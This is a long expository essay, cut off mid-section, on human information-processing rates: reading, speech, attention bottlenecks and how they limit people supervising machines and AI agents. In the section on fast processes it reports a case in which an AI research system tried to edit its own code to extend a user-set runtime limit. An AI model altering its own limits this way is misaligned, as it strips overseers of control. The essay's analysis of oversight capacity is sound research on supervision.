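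The object-recognition figure comes from an experiment that Sziklai published in 1956. He showed 50 people a frame of 16 line drawings for half a second. All recognised at least one object, most named two, and one person named three. If each name is a choice from 1,000 common nouns, it carries about 10 bits (the paper has 20, apparently another slip), and two names in half a second make 40 bits per second. But the viewers could name any of the 16 drawings, and if chance decided which two they picked, the mutual-information formula subtracts the uncertainty in that choice. The two names then convey only about 12 bits, or 24 bits per second. The half second also covers only the time the drawings were visible, and the viewers may have kept working out what they had seen after the screen went blank.

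Reading is stronger evidence of a higher rate than the 39 bits per second for speech, which includes much of the redundancy of language. Each pause of a reader's eye lasts 200 to 250 milliseconds and covers seven to nine letters, so a reader gets through 28 to 45 letters per second. At one bit per letter, that is three to four times the expert typist's rate. A different estimate of the entropy of English wouldn't change this ratio, because both rates use the same estimate. But the calculation doesn't measure how much the reader takes in. Speed readers can reach about 60 letters per second, with worse comprehension.

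The estimate of one bit per letter has its own uncertainty. Shannon had people guess a text letter by letter in 1951, and their guesses put the entropy somewhere between about 0.6 and 1.3 bits. The typist could therefore be working at 6 bits per second or at 13. The problem is a general one, as *On the information rate of phones, syllables and words* (2026) explains. Nobody knows the true probability of the next word or letter, so researchers substitute the probability P that some model of the language assigns to it:

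bit rate = −(1/D) Σ log2 P(unit | all the units before it)

Here D is the duration of the recording, and the sum runs over every unit in it. The average bit rate rises as the model's predictions get worse, so a better language model would lower the typist's score even if the typing stayed the same.

### A hundred million to one

Zheng and Meister care less about the exact speed of behaviour than about how far it falls below the capacity of the senses. They begin with a single cone, one of the cells in the eye that provide daylight vision. Its voltage has a range of about 100 millivolts and fluctuates by about 1 millivolt at random, so it has about 100 distinguishable levels, or 6.6 bits. The signal has a bandwidth of about 20 hertz, which allows 40 independent readings per second:

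6.6 bits × 40 per second ≈ 270 bits/s

6 million cones × 270 bits/s ≈ 1.6 × 10^9 bits/s

The eye takes in roughly 10^9 bits per second, while behaviour expresses 10 bits per second, a ratio of 10^8. "The Unbearable Slowness of Being" calls this ratio the "sifting number", because the brain appears to pick one useful bit from every hundred million.

The ratio depends heavily on where it is measured. The optic nerve has about a million fibres, which could carry 10^8 bits per second if each fired 50 spikes per second at 2 bits per spike, so the retina has already compressed the signal at least tenfold. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) gives a lower estimate of about 10^7 bits per second for the output of the retina. *The restless brain* puts it at 10^6, with only 10^4 reaching the layer of the visual cortex where most of the input arrives. With 10 bits per second of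 behaviour, the ratio would be between 100,000 and 10 million at the optic nerve and about 1,000 at the cortex.

The two sides of the ratio are also measured differently. Zheng and Meister count the typist's output after removing the redundancy of English, but they count the eye's full capacity, as if every cone's signal were independent. In an ordinary scene, neighbouring cones receive nearly the same light much of the time. Sound shows how much difference redundancy can make. According to *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, an ear listening at CD quality receives 705,600 bits per second, while telephone systems keep speech intelligible at 4,750 to 23,850. The telephone therefore discards at least 96% of the signal before it reaches the listener's brain. Removing redundancy from the eye's input would shrink the ratio by an unknown factor, though it would probably remain very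 large.

### Photographic memory and other objections

Many people find 10 bits per second implausibly slow, and one reason they give is photographic memory. Zheng and Meister reply that anyone who could memorise a page at a glance would sweep the memory championships, and nobody has. They know of one scientific report that conflicts with their figure. In 1970 Stromeyer and Psotka described a person who viewed two patterns of 10,000 random dots on different days, one with each eye, and could combine them in memory to see a shape in depth. The person viewed each pattern for two minutes, and so would have absorbed at least 83 bits per second. Zheng and Meister doubt the report, partly because the brain combines the signals from the two eyes at a very early stage of visual processing, and a remembered image would somehow have to re-enter there. They also take the lack of supporting reports as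 a sign that follow-up studies failed. This reason is weaker, because researchers may not have found anyone else to test.

Their other case is an artist who draws whole cities after seeing them from a helicopter. Suppose he flies for 45 minutes and then correctly draws 1,000 buildings, each in one of 1,000 possible styles. Each building's style takes about 10 bits to specify, so he has acquired about 10,000 bits in 2,700 seconds, or about 4 bits per second. At 100 bits per building, the rate would be 37 bits per second, but his drawings don't get the details of each building right.

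A second reason for doubt is that the world looks sharp and colourful all over, even at a glance. Zheng and Meister reply that this is an illusion. People see much less detail and colour a few degrees from the centre of gaze, as anyone can check by staring at one letter on a page and trying to read its neighbours. The whole scene seems sharp because people find detail wherever they point their eyes. Dinner guests also do badly when asked to close their eyes and describe the table. But this test measures what people can still report a moment later, so it is more convincing evidence of a limit on what they can use than of a limit on what they briefly see.

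Images might also change the brain in ways a person couldn't report. To estimate how much information this involves, Zheng and Meister use experiments in which raising kittens among vertical stripes altered the wiring of their visual cortex. Allowing for head tilts, the kittens saw lines at orientations spanning about 40 degrees instead of the usual 180. Even if their brains adapted perfectly, they learned only log2(180/40) ≈ 2 bits. Statistics of this kind are much the same in every part of a scene, so the brain doesn't have to learn them separately for each point.

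The kittens are a single well-documented case, and other unconscious learning could involve more information. Zheng and Meister accept this possibility but know of no convincing proposal for how it would work. If they are right that people absorb no more than 10 bits per second, a person who did so for a hundred years without sleeping would acquire about 3 × 10^10 bits, or just under 4 gigabytes.

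### Does walking count?

Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, objected that the estimate omits the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip. He told The New York Times that including them would give "a vastly higher bit rate", though he found the argument "pretty airtight" for conscious tasks and memories. In 2025 he and J. Andrew Pruszynski published a reply in *Nature Neuroscience* titled *The brain works at more than 10 bits per second*.

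Paradromics, a company that develops brain implants, has made a rough calculation for the whole body. It takes 14 major groups of joints, allows each 10 positions and samples them 10 times per second:

14 × log2 10 × 10 ≈ 465 bits/s

The company has a commercial interest in the subject. The calculation assumes that the joints move independently and that all positions are equally likely, but a walker's hips, knees and ankles move together in a repeating cycle, so the entropy of even this crude description is lower than calculated. The calculation also counts movements that make no difference to whether the walker stays upright. But ten positions per joint is very coarse, and a finer scale would raise the total.

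To settle the matter, researchers would have to disturb people's balance and count only the corrections that help. Zheng and Meister made a similar estimate from published recordings of a tethered fly that twisted in response to a rotating scene, and got 0.62 bits per second. A fly steering in one dimension is a poor model of a person crossing rough ground, but the result is a reason not to assume that fast, continuous control must carry a lot of information. Sauerbrei is right that the estimate leaves this control out, but how much it would add is unknown.

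In *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, Jiang (2026) uses the Rubik's cube to explain why the omission may not matter for the original claim. At any moment a skilled solver has only a few decisions to make, such as which face to turn next or whether to change strategy. Each turn also requires the fingers to grip, the muscles to coordinate and the eyes to confirm the result. This work is complex and precise, but it carries out a decision the solver has already made, so it adds nothing to the count. On this account, people can make decisions at a low rate while controlling their bodies at a much higher one.

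Other researchers prefer a somewhat higher figure, even for the part that Zheng and Meister measured. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* calls 10 bits per second contested and puts the serial stage of thought at "tens of bits per second". It also cites an older estimate, popularised by the writer Tor Nørretranders, that people consciously process at most about 40 bits per second. These numbers fit the upper half of Zheng and Meister's own table, so the dispute is partly over which tasks to treat as representative.

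### A limit on input and output, not on computation

These estimates measure how quickly a person can take in, or act on, differences that matter to some task, not how much computation the brain does in between. That computation can be large even when the output is small. AlexNet, an image-recognition network that Zheng and Meister discuss, uses 650,000 artificial neurons to assign a picture of about 1.2 million bits to one of 1,000 categories, an output of 10 bits. A single neuron in the cortex typically fires a few times per second, and at 2 bits per spike it transmits about as much information as the whole person. The prefrontal cortex alone, an area involved in planning and decisions, has about a billion neurons. No one has explained why it needs so many, or why people can still pursue only one train of thought at a time.

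The estimates also don't rule out a faster stream of thought that is never expressed in speech or movement. Zheng and Meister try to measure thinking directly with the game of Twenty Questions. If the guesser usually wins, the other player must have picked one of about 2^20, or a million, possible things in a few seconds, which is 10 bits per second or less. This estimate is loose because players choose elephants much more often than gaskets, which lowers the entropy, and because the game reveals only a player's final choice, not the alternatives that came to mind. Jiang considers the speed of any faster internal stream an open empirical question, while Zheng and Meister think people's sense of having one is an illusion and expect a brain implant to run into the same limit.

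Zheng and Meister consider many of their figures reliable only to within a factor of two, which hardly affects a ratio of a hundred million. Such errors matter more when deciding how people should work with computers, because typing conveys about 10 bits per second and reading about 40. In eight hours without a break, an expert typist could produce 288,000 bits, or 36 kilobytes, once the redundancy of English is removed. A reader could take in 100 to 160 kilobytes in the same time. People can therefore read text several times faster than they can write it, provided they don't need to stop and think.

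Machines can act much faster than either rate. According to Zheng and Meister, developers must slow their programs to a rate of actions a person can sustain before the programs may play against people in StarCraft tournaments using the same controls.

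## How fast can one person inform another?

Zheng and Meister's list of human information rates gives about 13 bits per second for people listening to English and 39 for speakers of 17 languages. The two figures rest on different assumptions about what a listener can already predict, so the gap between them doesn't mean that listeners miss two thirds of what they hear.

### Seventeen languages

The higher figure comes from *Different languages, similar encoding efficiency* (Coupé, Oh and colleagues, 2019), which recorded 170 adults reading aloud in their own languages, including Basque, Finnish, Thai and Vietnamese. Everyone read translations of the same 15 texts, each three to five sentences long. They read each text once silently and at least twice aloud, and the researchers used the second or third reading, which had fewer stumbles. The researchers then removed pauses longer than 150 milliseconds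 and counted the syllables per second.

Speakers averaged 6.63 syllables per second. The slowest spoke at about 4.3 and the fastest at 9.1, and much of the variation was between languages. In an earlier study by some of the same researchers, Spanish speakers averaged 7.82, English speakers 6.19 and Mandarin speakers 5.18.

To find out how much each syllable carries, Coupé and colleagues used large collections of written text in each language and measured how hard a syllable is to predict from the one before it:

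bits per syllable = −Σ p(x, y) log2 [p(x, y) / p(x)]

Here p(x) is how often syllable x occurs and p(x, y) is how often x occurs with y straight after it, so the fraction is the probability of y once x is known. Suppose "py" follows "hap" three quarters of the time and "pen" follows it the rest of the time. Then "py" carries 0.42 bits, "pen" carries 2 bits, and the average after "hap" is 0.81 bits. The formula averages over every pair in the language. For the first syllable of a word, the calculation uses only the fact that a word is starting, not the rest of the sentence.

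The results ran from 4.8 bits per syllable for Basque to 8.0 for Vietnamese. CNRS, the French research agency that employs some of the team, explains in *Similar information rates across languages, despite divergent speech rates* (2019) that 8 bits amounts to guessing among 256 equally likely syllables. Multiplying by speed gives the information rate:

syllables per second × bits per syllable = bits per second

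The mean information rate was 39.15 bits per second, with a standard deviation of 5.10. People speak faster in languages whose syllables carry less information. To reach 39 bits per second, a Basque speaker would need to say 8.1 syllables per second and a Vietnamese speaker only 4.9.

The trade-off isn't perfect, so languages don't all share one information rate. In Coupé and colleagues' statistical model, a typical language differs from the mean by about 13% in speed and about 8% in information rate. They suggest that a dense language spoken fast would strain the speaker and might overload the listener, while a sparse language spoken slowly would make every turn longer and force people to hold more in memory. This is plausible, but they recorded only speakers and didn't test comprehension.

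A reader commenting on Language Log's *Speed vs. efficiency in speech production and reception* (2019) pointed out that the sample also leaves out several of the world's largest language families, and that all its Indo-European languages come from Europe. *Human Languages with Greater Information Density Increase Communication Speed* (2021) disputes the trade-off, arguing that denser languages communicate faster but that conversations in them are narrower.

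### From 39 bits to 13

A listener who follows a sentence can predict much more than the next syllable of a half-finished word. Coupé and colleagues based their estimate on how predictable each syllable is from the one before it. They also calculated a version that ignores the previous syllable, which they treat as an approximate upper limit, and they add that a wider context would refine their estimate. A wider context should lower it, because knowing more of what came before never makes the next syllable harder to predict on average.

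Bergey and DeDeo (2024), in *From "um" to "yeah"*, used a language model to estimate how probable each word was in 1,469 video calls between English speakers. The model had a much wider context, the previous 128 tokens (words or pieces of words), which is over half a minute of talk. In nearly 55,000 uninterrupted runs of 12 words, speakers averaged 4.04 bits per word and 13.21 bits per second. More than a tenth of the words carried less than half a bit.

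One of their examples is the word "protein" in the sentence "people need to eat more fish, which provides healthy protein". If "protein" made up one in every 16,384 words of English, it would carry 14 bits on its own. If the sentence so far gives it a one-in-eight chance of coming next, it carries 3 bits. The speaker makes the same sounds in both cases, but the word carries less information in the second because the listener expects it more.

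The count would be higher still for a listener who could predict nothing. English has almost 7,000 different syllables, and if they were all equally likely, each would carry 12.8 bits. At 6.19 syllables per second, English speech would then convey 79 bits per second.

| Estimate | Speech | What the listener can use to predict | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| No prediction | English at 6.19 syllables per second | Only the list of possible syllables | 79 |
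| Coupé and colleagues | Texts read aloud in 17 languages | The previous syllable, if it is in the same word | 39 |
| Zheng and Meister | English narration at 160 words per minute | The general predictability of English text | 13 |
| Bergey and DeDeo | English conversation | The last half-minute of talk | 13 |

Zheng and Meister's 13 comes from the same sum they used for the typist. They start from the speed recommended for narrating an instructional presentation:

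160 words/min ÷ 60 × 5 characters/word × 1 bit/character ≈ 13 bits/s

The close agreement with Bergey and DeDeo is partly luck. Zheng and Meister assume 5 bits per word, about a quarter more than Bergey and DeDeo measured. But the people on the video calls spoke at about 196 words per minute (13.21 ÷ 4.04 = 3.27 words per second), well above the recommended 160, so the two differences nearly cancel. Still, the two estimates come from different methods, and both are about a third of 39 bits per second.

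Bergey and DeDeo attribute the gap to context. Some of it may come from differences between the recordings, since Coupé's speakers had practised their texts and the researchers had removed the longer pauses, while "um", "uh" and "like" made up 6% of the words in the video calls. The estimate also depends on how well the language model predicts speech. The true rate would be lower than 13 bits per second for listeners who predict better than the model because they can see gestures or know the speaker, and higher for distracted listeners who predict worse. The figure is also an average over a few seconds of ordinary talk, so it doesn't limit how much information someone could put into a prepared sentence.

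*What Needs to be Known* (Moore, 2025) describes 39 bits per second as the rate at the phonetic level and 13 bits per second as the rate at the level of words. The word-level rate is more relevant for someone who knows the language and is following the conversation, and it is close to the 10 bits per second at which people act.

### Speaking, listening and reading

Words per minute are easier to compare than bits, because counting bits requires estimating what the listener could predict. *How many words do we read per minute?* (Brysbaert, 2019) combined 190 studies with 18,573 participants and found that adults silently read English non-fiction at an average of 238 words per minute. Most adults read between 175 and 300. They read fiction faster, at 260, because its words are shorter. Textbooks had long given 300 as the normal speed, partly because of tests that used very short or easy passages.

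| Activity | Words per minute |
|---|---|
| Narrating an audiobook | 140–180 |
| Reading aloud | 183 |
| Talking on a video call, without interruption | about 196 |
| Reading non-fiction silently | 238 |
| Reading fiction silently | 260 |
| Following speeded-up speech | up to about 270 |

The last row comes from *A Lingering Question Addressed* (Kuperman, Kyröläinen and colleagues, 2021), which tested listening and silent reading in the same people with matched texts. Comprehension held up when the recordings ran at 270 words per minute and dropped steeply at 315. The same people read silently at 269 words per minute. A 160-word-a-minute audiobook played at one and a half times its speed runs at 240 words per minute, which is within the range these listeners could follow.

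Other experiments found that comprehension starts to fall at speeds well below 270 words per minute. A 1969 review that Brysbaert cites concluded that it declines slowly up to about 275 words per minute and faster after that. In another study, any increase in the speed of a recorded formal lecture reduced how much students understood. How much a listener loses evidently depends on how difficult the material is and how closely the test checks comprehension.

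### Is the limit in the ears or in the ideas?

Listeners seem to lose the meaning of fast speech before they lose the words, which suggests that hearing does not set the limit. Ghitza (2014), in *Behavioral evidence for the role of cortical θ oscillations*, reports that people recognise speeded-up speech flawlessly at moderate compression and fail sharply only when it runs more than three times faster than normal. Three times a narrator's 160 words per minute would be 480, far beyond the point where Kuperman's listeners stopped following the text. The comparison is rough, because the experiments used different material and recognising words is easier than understanding a passage. But in the lecture study too, people still answered well on strings of numbers and letters at nearly twice the normal speed, although comprehension of the lecture had begun to fall with the slightest compression.

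Even recognising words takes longer than hearing the sounds. Inserting regular silences into sped-up speech makes it much easier to understand, according to *How can audiovisual pathways enhance the temporal resolution of time-compressed speech*. The silences can't restore detail lost when the speech was sped up, so they must help by giving the listener more time to process each piece.

The similar speeds of reading and listening also suggest that the two share a limit beyond the eye and the ear. Another possibility is that eye movements limit reading. At four pauses a second and seven letters a pause, a reader could take in only about 280 words per minute, however easy the text was. Reading and listening would then have separate limits that happen to be close. Brysbaert prefers the simpler view that reading speed needs no special explanation, since people read about as fast as they can follow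 speech.

Speakers have a different problem, because they must first find the words. In 1901, the psychologist Edmund Huey tested twenty students, who read a novel aloud at 213 words per minute and reached 275 when they hurried, so people can speak fast enough for a fast listener if somebody else has written the text. Bergey and DeDeo found that in conversation, a word right after "um", "uh" or "like" carried 1.71 bits more than it otherwise would, a large difference given that the average word carries 4.04. Speakers also paused before less predictable words and drew out the word before them. This is what one would expect if surprising words take longer to retrieve.

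Bit counts miss some of this effort. Bergey and DeDeo imagine a teacher telling a student, "you did so badly on this exam that your grade is". The next word is almost certainly "F", so it carries very little information, but the teacher may still stop to check it because a mistake would be serious. The effort of writing is even harder to see in the result, and new ideas take far longer to form than to hear. An author who spends 2,000 hours on a 100,000-word book averages 50 words an hour, which a reader gets through in about 13 seconds.

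### Friends and strangers

Two people who already know a lot in common need to say less. If M is what the speaker wants to convey and K is everything the two already share, the number of bits the speaker has to send is, on average, at least

H(M|K) = H(M) − I(M; K)

H(M) is the uncertainty a stranger would have about the message, and I(M; K) is the part that the shared knowledge removes.

Suppose two engineers are looking for a fault in a system that could fail in 4,096 equally likely ways, so that naming the fault takes 12 bits. Together they narrow it down to a list of four. One of them then runs a test and says "it's the third one". This takes only 2 bits, because they had already worked out the other 10. A newcomer would learn almost nothing from the same words without the list. The engineers would have to name the fault in full, and also explain it if the newcomer had never met that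 kind of fault.

The shared knowledge works like the codebook in a compression scheme. It shortens every later message, but both people have to acquire it first, often at 13 bits per second or less. People who have trained together for years can then tell each other a lot in conversations that sound almost empty to an outsider. Moore gives the example of someone asking a relative where a lost object is. The answer "I do not know" can shrink to "dunno" or even a nasal grunt and still be understood.

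Strangers can also have different codebooks without realising it. In Britain, to "table" a motion is to put it forward for discussion, while in the United States it usually means to postpone it. A British and an American committee member could hear the word perfectly and still understand opposite things, and repeating it more clearly or sending it faster wouldn't correct the misunderstanding.

People build up some common ground while they talk. *Construction Repetition Reduces Information Rate in Dialogue* (2022) found that conversation partners repeat phrases and that each repetition carries less information than the last, which helps explain why the information rate of a dialogue often falls as it goes on. The repetition may simply make the talk easier to follow, but a repeated phrase can also stand for something the two people worked out earlier.

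Listeners also help set the pace. In the video calls, a listener said "yeah", "mhmm" or something similar every 23 seconds on average without taking over the conversation. Bergey and DeDeo found that the speaker's words became more predictable just before one of these signals and less predictable just after it, as if the listener were asking for something new. A recording can't adjust to its audience this way. The pattern is only a correlation, though, and the timestamps were slightly off in about seven of the 20 cases the researchers checked by hand.

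People using a second language lose some of the most basic knowledge they would otherwise share. *Information encoding and transmission profiles of first-language (L1) and second-language (L2) speech* compared first- and second-language speakers reading the same texts in English, French and Spanish. The second-language speakers produced fewer syllables per second and used more syllables for the same text, so they conveyed substantially less of the text each second. International teams face this slowdown in addition to the time and effort any group spends on coordination.

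### Copying a book

For a book of 100,000 words, the measured speeds give these times:

| Method | Time |
|---|---|
| Narrating it as an audiobook | 9.3–11.9 hours |
| Reading it aloud | 9.1 hours |
| Reading it silently, as non-fiction | 7.0 hours |
| Reading it silently, as fiction | 6.4 hours |
| Listening at 270 words per minute | 6.2 hours |
| Copying the file at 100 megabits per second | 0.05 seconds |

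For the file, take five letters and a space per word and one byte (8 bits) per character:

100,000 words × 6 characters × 8 bits = 4.8 million bits

4.8 million bits ÷ 100 million bits/s = 0.048 s

Zheng and Meister mention 100 megabits per second as the speed below which people start to worry about their home Wi-Fi. At that speed, copying the book takes about 1/500,000 of the time a person needs to read it. If software could compress the text to one bit per character, the file would shrink to 600,000 bits and copy in 6 milliseconds.

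The seven hours cover only one reading, after which the reader will have forgotten most of the wording. The record holder for memorising binary digits absorbed 4.9 bits per second. At that rate, memorising the 500,000 bits that Zheng and Meister's calculation gives for the book would take 28 hours without a break. The reading researcher Ronald Carver proposed that people slow down to 200 words per minute when studying for a test and to 138 when memorising. At those speeds, the book would take 8.3 or 12.1 hours. Brysbaert found no evidence for such separate speeds, except between reading a text and scanning it. None of these numbers measures how long it takes to understand the book.

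Copying is fast because the receiving computer only has to store the same bits in the same order, without working out what they mean. Copying a book to a reader's laptop leaves the reader knowing no more than before. To understand an argument, a reader has to connect it with what they already know, fill in the steps the author left out and perhaps give up an old belief, so two people can read identical copies and form different ideas.

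Faster delivery therefore saves less time than the table suggests. Suppose a student needs 300 hours to master a textbook of 100,000 words, including seven hours for a first reading. Delivering the words instantly would save about 2% of that time. A direct link between two brains would also save little time if, as Bostrom argued, each brain stores its concepts in its own way.

Computers that run the same software can pass on abilities by copying them. Copying a 100-gigabyte trained neural network over the same home connection would take a little over two hours. With suitable hardware, the second computer could then do whatever the first could do with that network, because it would perform the same calculations on the same numbers. A surgeon can't copy thirty years of experience to a trainee, who has to rebuild it from explanations, demonstrations and practice.

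## What does limited attention do to real-time work with machines?

The rates in the last two sections come from people doing one thing at a time. Someone working with machines in real time often has to handle several things at once, and a correct response can come too late to help.

*Dual-Task Interference in Simple Tasks* (Pashler, 1994) reviews decades of experiments in which even two very easy tasks interfered badly with each other. People tend to think they are good at doing two things at once, since they talk while driving and read magazines on exercise bicycles.

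### The second task waits

In a typical experiment, a tone sounds and the person presses one key if it is high and another if it is low. A letter then appears after a gap that the experimenter varies, and the person names it aloud. With a gap of a second, both responses are as fast as usual. With a very short gap, the person responds to the tone almost as fast as usual but names the letter late, and every millisecond taken off the gap can add nearly a millisecond to the delay.

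Psychologists call this delay the psychological refractory period, after the moment when a neuron that has just fired won't readily fire again. *Central as well as Peripheral Attentional Bottlenecks in Dual-Task Performance* puts it at several hundred milliseconds, about as long as people in Hick's experiments took to choose between two lamps.

The delay also appears when people answer one signal by hand and the other with their voice, eyes or feet, so clumsy fingers can't explain it. Surprise can't explain it either, because the delay persists when the gap is the same on every trial and nearly disappears when the person is free to ignore the tone.

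Pashler's explanation divides each task into perceiving the signal, choosing a response and carrying it out. Two tasks can overlap in perception and movement, but the choosing stage handles only one task at a time. This is the central bottleneck. If P, C and M are the times for perceiving, choosing and moving, and G is the gap between the signals, then

letter reaction time = max(P_tone + C_tone − G, P_letter) + C_letter + M_letter

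The "max" takes the larger of two waits, because choosing a response to the letter can't begin until the person has both recognised the letter and finished choosing a response to the tone. Suppose that in each task perceiving takes 100 milliseconds, choosing takes 300 and moving takes 100. The letter task alone would take 500 milliseconds. The model then predicts:

| Gap between tone and letter | Letter reaction time | Delay |
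|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | 800 ms | 300 ms |
| 100 ms | 700 ms | 200 ms |
| 200 ms | 600 ms | 100 ms |
| 300 ms or more | 500 ms | none |

Pashler compares the choosing stage to a bank with one teller. If the customer in front chats with the teller, both customers finish late. If he counts his money after leaving the window, the customer behind loses no time. The customer behind can also fill in her deposit slip slowly while she waits, without finishing any later.

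Experiments have confirmed all three patterns. When people had to answer the first signal with three keypresses instead of one, they took 489 milliseconds longer to finish, but their response to the second signal slowed by only 64 milliseconds. Making the second signal fainter delays the response less when the gap is short, because the person would have been waiting anyway. In the formula, this lengthens P_letter, which is inside the "max", so the wait can absorb the extra time. Making the rule for the second response harder lengthens C_letter, which the wait can't absorb. In one experiment, people pressed a key according to the size of a shape, and scrambling the order of the keys added about 60 milliseconds at both short and long gaps.

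The bottleneck delays not only keypresses but also recalling a memorised word pair and rotating an image in the mind. It doesn't delay recognising a familiar shape or finding a known target in a display. This evidence suggests that a supervisor can notice a warning light while choosing an answer to a question, but can't begin deciding what to do about the light until they have chosen the answer.

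### Can people share the bottleneck or escape it?

Some psychologists agree that people have a limited capacity for making choices but think they can divide it between tasks. *Advancing an account of hierarchical dual-task control* describes this as allocating capacity to two tasks in graded amounts. Suppose two signals arrive together and each choice needs 300 milliseconds of a person's full capacity. If the person makes one choice at a time, the first finishes after 300 milliseconds and the second after 600. If they split their capacity equally, both choices finish after 600 milliseconds, so sharing delays one choice without speeding up the other.

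According to *Dual task interference on early perceptual processing*, the one-at-a-time account is the simplest explanation when the instructions give the first task priority. But the dispute matters less to someone supervising machines than to psychologists, because under either account, making two choices together takes at least as long as making them one after the other.

*A computational theory of executive cognitive processes and multiple-task performance* (1997) offers a more optimistic account, arguing that people can apply separate sets of rules at the same time. The delay might then come partly from people choosing to take the tasks in turn, as *Sequential adjustments of task-pair control in dual-task contexts* explains. If so, they should be able to learn to do both tasks at once.

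Evidence is mixed on whether practice can remove the interference between two tasks. *Virtually Perfect Time Sharing in Dual-Task Performance* reported that after fairly modest practice, at least some people could do two tasks together with almost no loss. *Virtually no evidence for virtually perfect time-sharing* (2004) argued that flaws in such experiments had hidden the interference, and found interference after reducing those flaws. *Learning to achieve perfect, timesharing* (2005) may explain both results. In its computer model, practice shortens the bottleneck to 50 milliseconds at most, and the measured slowdown from doing both tasks is often below 10 milliseconds. A bottleneck that short would seldom be busy when the other task needed it, so it could remain but be very hard to detect.

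More recently, Torsten Schubert and two colleagues had people indicate the size of a circle with their right hand while saying whether a tone was high, medium or low, for up to twelve days. The participants became faster and made fewer mistakes. But the two tasks still did not run fully in parallel, and even tiny changes to them brought back errors and delays, according to a university press release on the study (Leonhardt, 2026, *Psychology*).

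A June 2026 paper by Cox and colleagues presents contrary evidence. According to ScienceAlert's *Your brain really can learn to multitask and scientists just revealed how*, brain scans after long practice showed image processing shifting towards the back of the brain, bypassing its usual route. Cox told Georgetown University that two tasks become compatible only if people can train fully separate neural circuits for them. The two studies may not conflict, because participants in the Cox study sorted images into categories, and enough practice might turn this from a choice into recognition, which Pashler already placed outside the bottleneck.

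Practice helps most when the same signal always calls for the same response. Much of a supervisor's work is different, because supervisors mainly handle cases that nobody could reduce to a rule beforehand.

Researchers haven't agreed on a neural cause for the limit. *Central as well as Peripheral Attentional Bottlenecks* links the delay to activity in the lateral prefrontal cortices, at the sides of the front of the brain. But this activity doesn't explain why one choice has to wait for another. Pashler points out that the bottleneck need not be in one place. The mechanism could be spread across the brain, or two areas could each be able to make choices but suppress the other while doing so.

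### A few things in mind

Supervising several machines also means remembering what each is doing. In 1956 the psychologist George Miller put the number of items people can hold in immediate memory at about seven. In 2001 Nelson Cowan argued that the number is closer to four when people can't rehearse or group the items. The figure depends on what counts as one item. An experienced programmer, for example, may remember a whole procedure as a single item.

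Grouping lets people handle much larger problems than these numbers suggest. Aenugu (2026), in *Mathematics for and by Human Cognition*, calculates how much it can save. If a person can compare C items at a time and has arranged N items in a hierarchy, then finding one of them takes roughly

C × log_C N comparisons

If 256 items are grouped under headings so that a person sees only four choices at each of four levels, finding one item takes at most 4 × 4 = 16 comparisons, where a flat list could require 256. A supervisor can review a large project in the same way by reading the headings and opening only the parts that look wrong. This works only if the headings are accurate, because a supervisor has no reason to look for an error under a heading that reads "all tests passed".

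Switching between tasks also takes time. Janczyk and Kunde (2020) distinguish the delay from the switch itself from a "mixing cost", which slows people down whenever they have to do two tasks in the same period instead of repeating one. In the laboratory these delays are usually a fraction of a second, because the rules are simple and the person already knows them. Returning to half-finished software can take minutes, because the person must recall its purpose, what the agent has tried and why the last attempt failed.

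### When the process is faster than the person

All this limits how soon a person can respond, whatever their information rate:

delay = time to notice + time to choose + time to act + delay in the equipment

If a faulty program deletes 1,000 files per second and its operator needs half a second to notice and press "stop", 500 files are gone by then. A larger screen or a faster keyboard hardly changes that number. Better equipment can shorten parts of the delay, but it doesn't remove the time needed to choose.

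A late correction can also be worse than none. Suppose a machine drifts left and right in a regular wave, and an operator pushes against whatever drift they see, with a delay d. If a full wave takes exactly 2d, each push arrives half a wave late:

−sin(2π(t − d)/2d) = +sin(2πt/2d)

If the operator's correction arrives half a cycle late, it pushes the machine in the same direction as the drift and makes the drift larger. For a person with a delay of 0.3 seconds, this happens when the machine swings back and forth once every 0.6 seconds. The operator can do better by anticipating the next swing, but only if the swings are predictable.

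For fast processes, people therefore have to decide in advance. They can set a speed limit or a spending cap, or have the machine shut itself down when a reading goes too high. But this works only if the machine can't change the rule. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), published by the research institute Data & Society, describes a case from tests of The AI Scientist, Sakana AI's system for automating research. Users could limit how long an experiment ran. When experiments took too long, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of shortening the experiments.

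The other option is to make the machine stop and wait. The person then has as long as they need to decide, but every pause takes some of their attention, and with enough machines, some have to wait while the person deals with others.

### How many agents can one person run?

The computer scientists Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich proposed an estimate for robots that applies equally well to software agents. Fan-out is the number of machines one person can keep usefully at work:

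fan-out = (time an agent works unattended ÷ time each check takes) + 1

If an agent works for 20 minutes and then needs a five-minute check, the fan-out is 20/5 + 1 = 5. While the person checks one agent, the other four keep working. Checking those four takes 20 minutes, by which time the first agent has finished its next 20 minutes of work.

| Minutes unattended | Minutes per check | Fan-out |
|---|---|---|
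| 20 | 5 | 5 |
| 20 | 7 (two of them spent recalling the task) | 3.9 |
| 20 | 10 | 3 |
| 20 | 20 | 2 |
| 20 | 40 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 5 | 1.8 |
| 120 | 5 | 25 |
| 120 | 30 | 5 |

The row with 4 minutes describes an agent that does the same work five times faster. Its operator gets results sooner but can keep fewer agents busy, because each check takes as long as before. The last two rows describe an agent that can work alone for two hours. An operator can supervise 25 of these agents if a check still takes five minutes. If six times as much work takes six times as long to check, the fan-out is still 5. More capable agents raise fan-out only if checking time grows more slowly than the work.

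The formula also assumes that agents never need attention at the same moment. If working and checking times vary randomly around averages of 20 and 5 minutes (following the exponential distribution that queueing theorists often use), a person with five agents completes about 9.6 checks per hour instead of 12. On average, one of the five agents is waiting for a check to begin. Someone with 25 agents also can't keep them all in mind, so they are likely to spend more time at the start of each check remembering what that agent was doing.

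Subtle errors are a bigger problem for the formula, because it counts busy agents and not correct results. Someone who approved every run after ten seconds would have a fan-out of 121. Suppose one run in five contains an error, and a person does 12 five-minute checks per hour. If the errors are obvious, the checks might catch 90% of them, and about one bad result would get through every four hours. If the errors are subtle and the checks catch only half, 1.2 bad results get through every hour. Catching 90% again might take 20 minutes per check, which would lower the fan-out to 2 and the number of checked runs to three per hour.

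Passi and Singh argue that highly reliable agents can be harder to oversee than unreliable ones, because people become complacent. If one run in 500 is faulty, a person who checks 12 runs an hour sees a faulty one about once every 42 hours of checking.

### Code review under load

Software companies now provide the best evidence of what happens when machines produce work faster than people can check it. Programmers submit changes to shared code as pull requests, which a colleague normally reads before anyone merges them.

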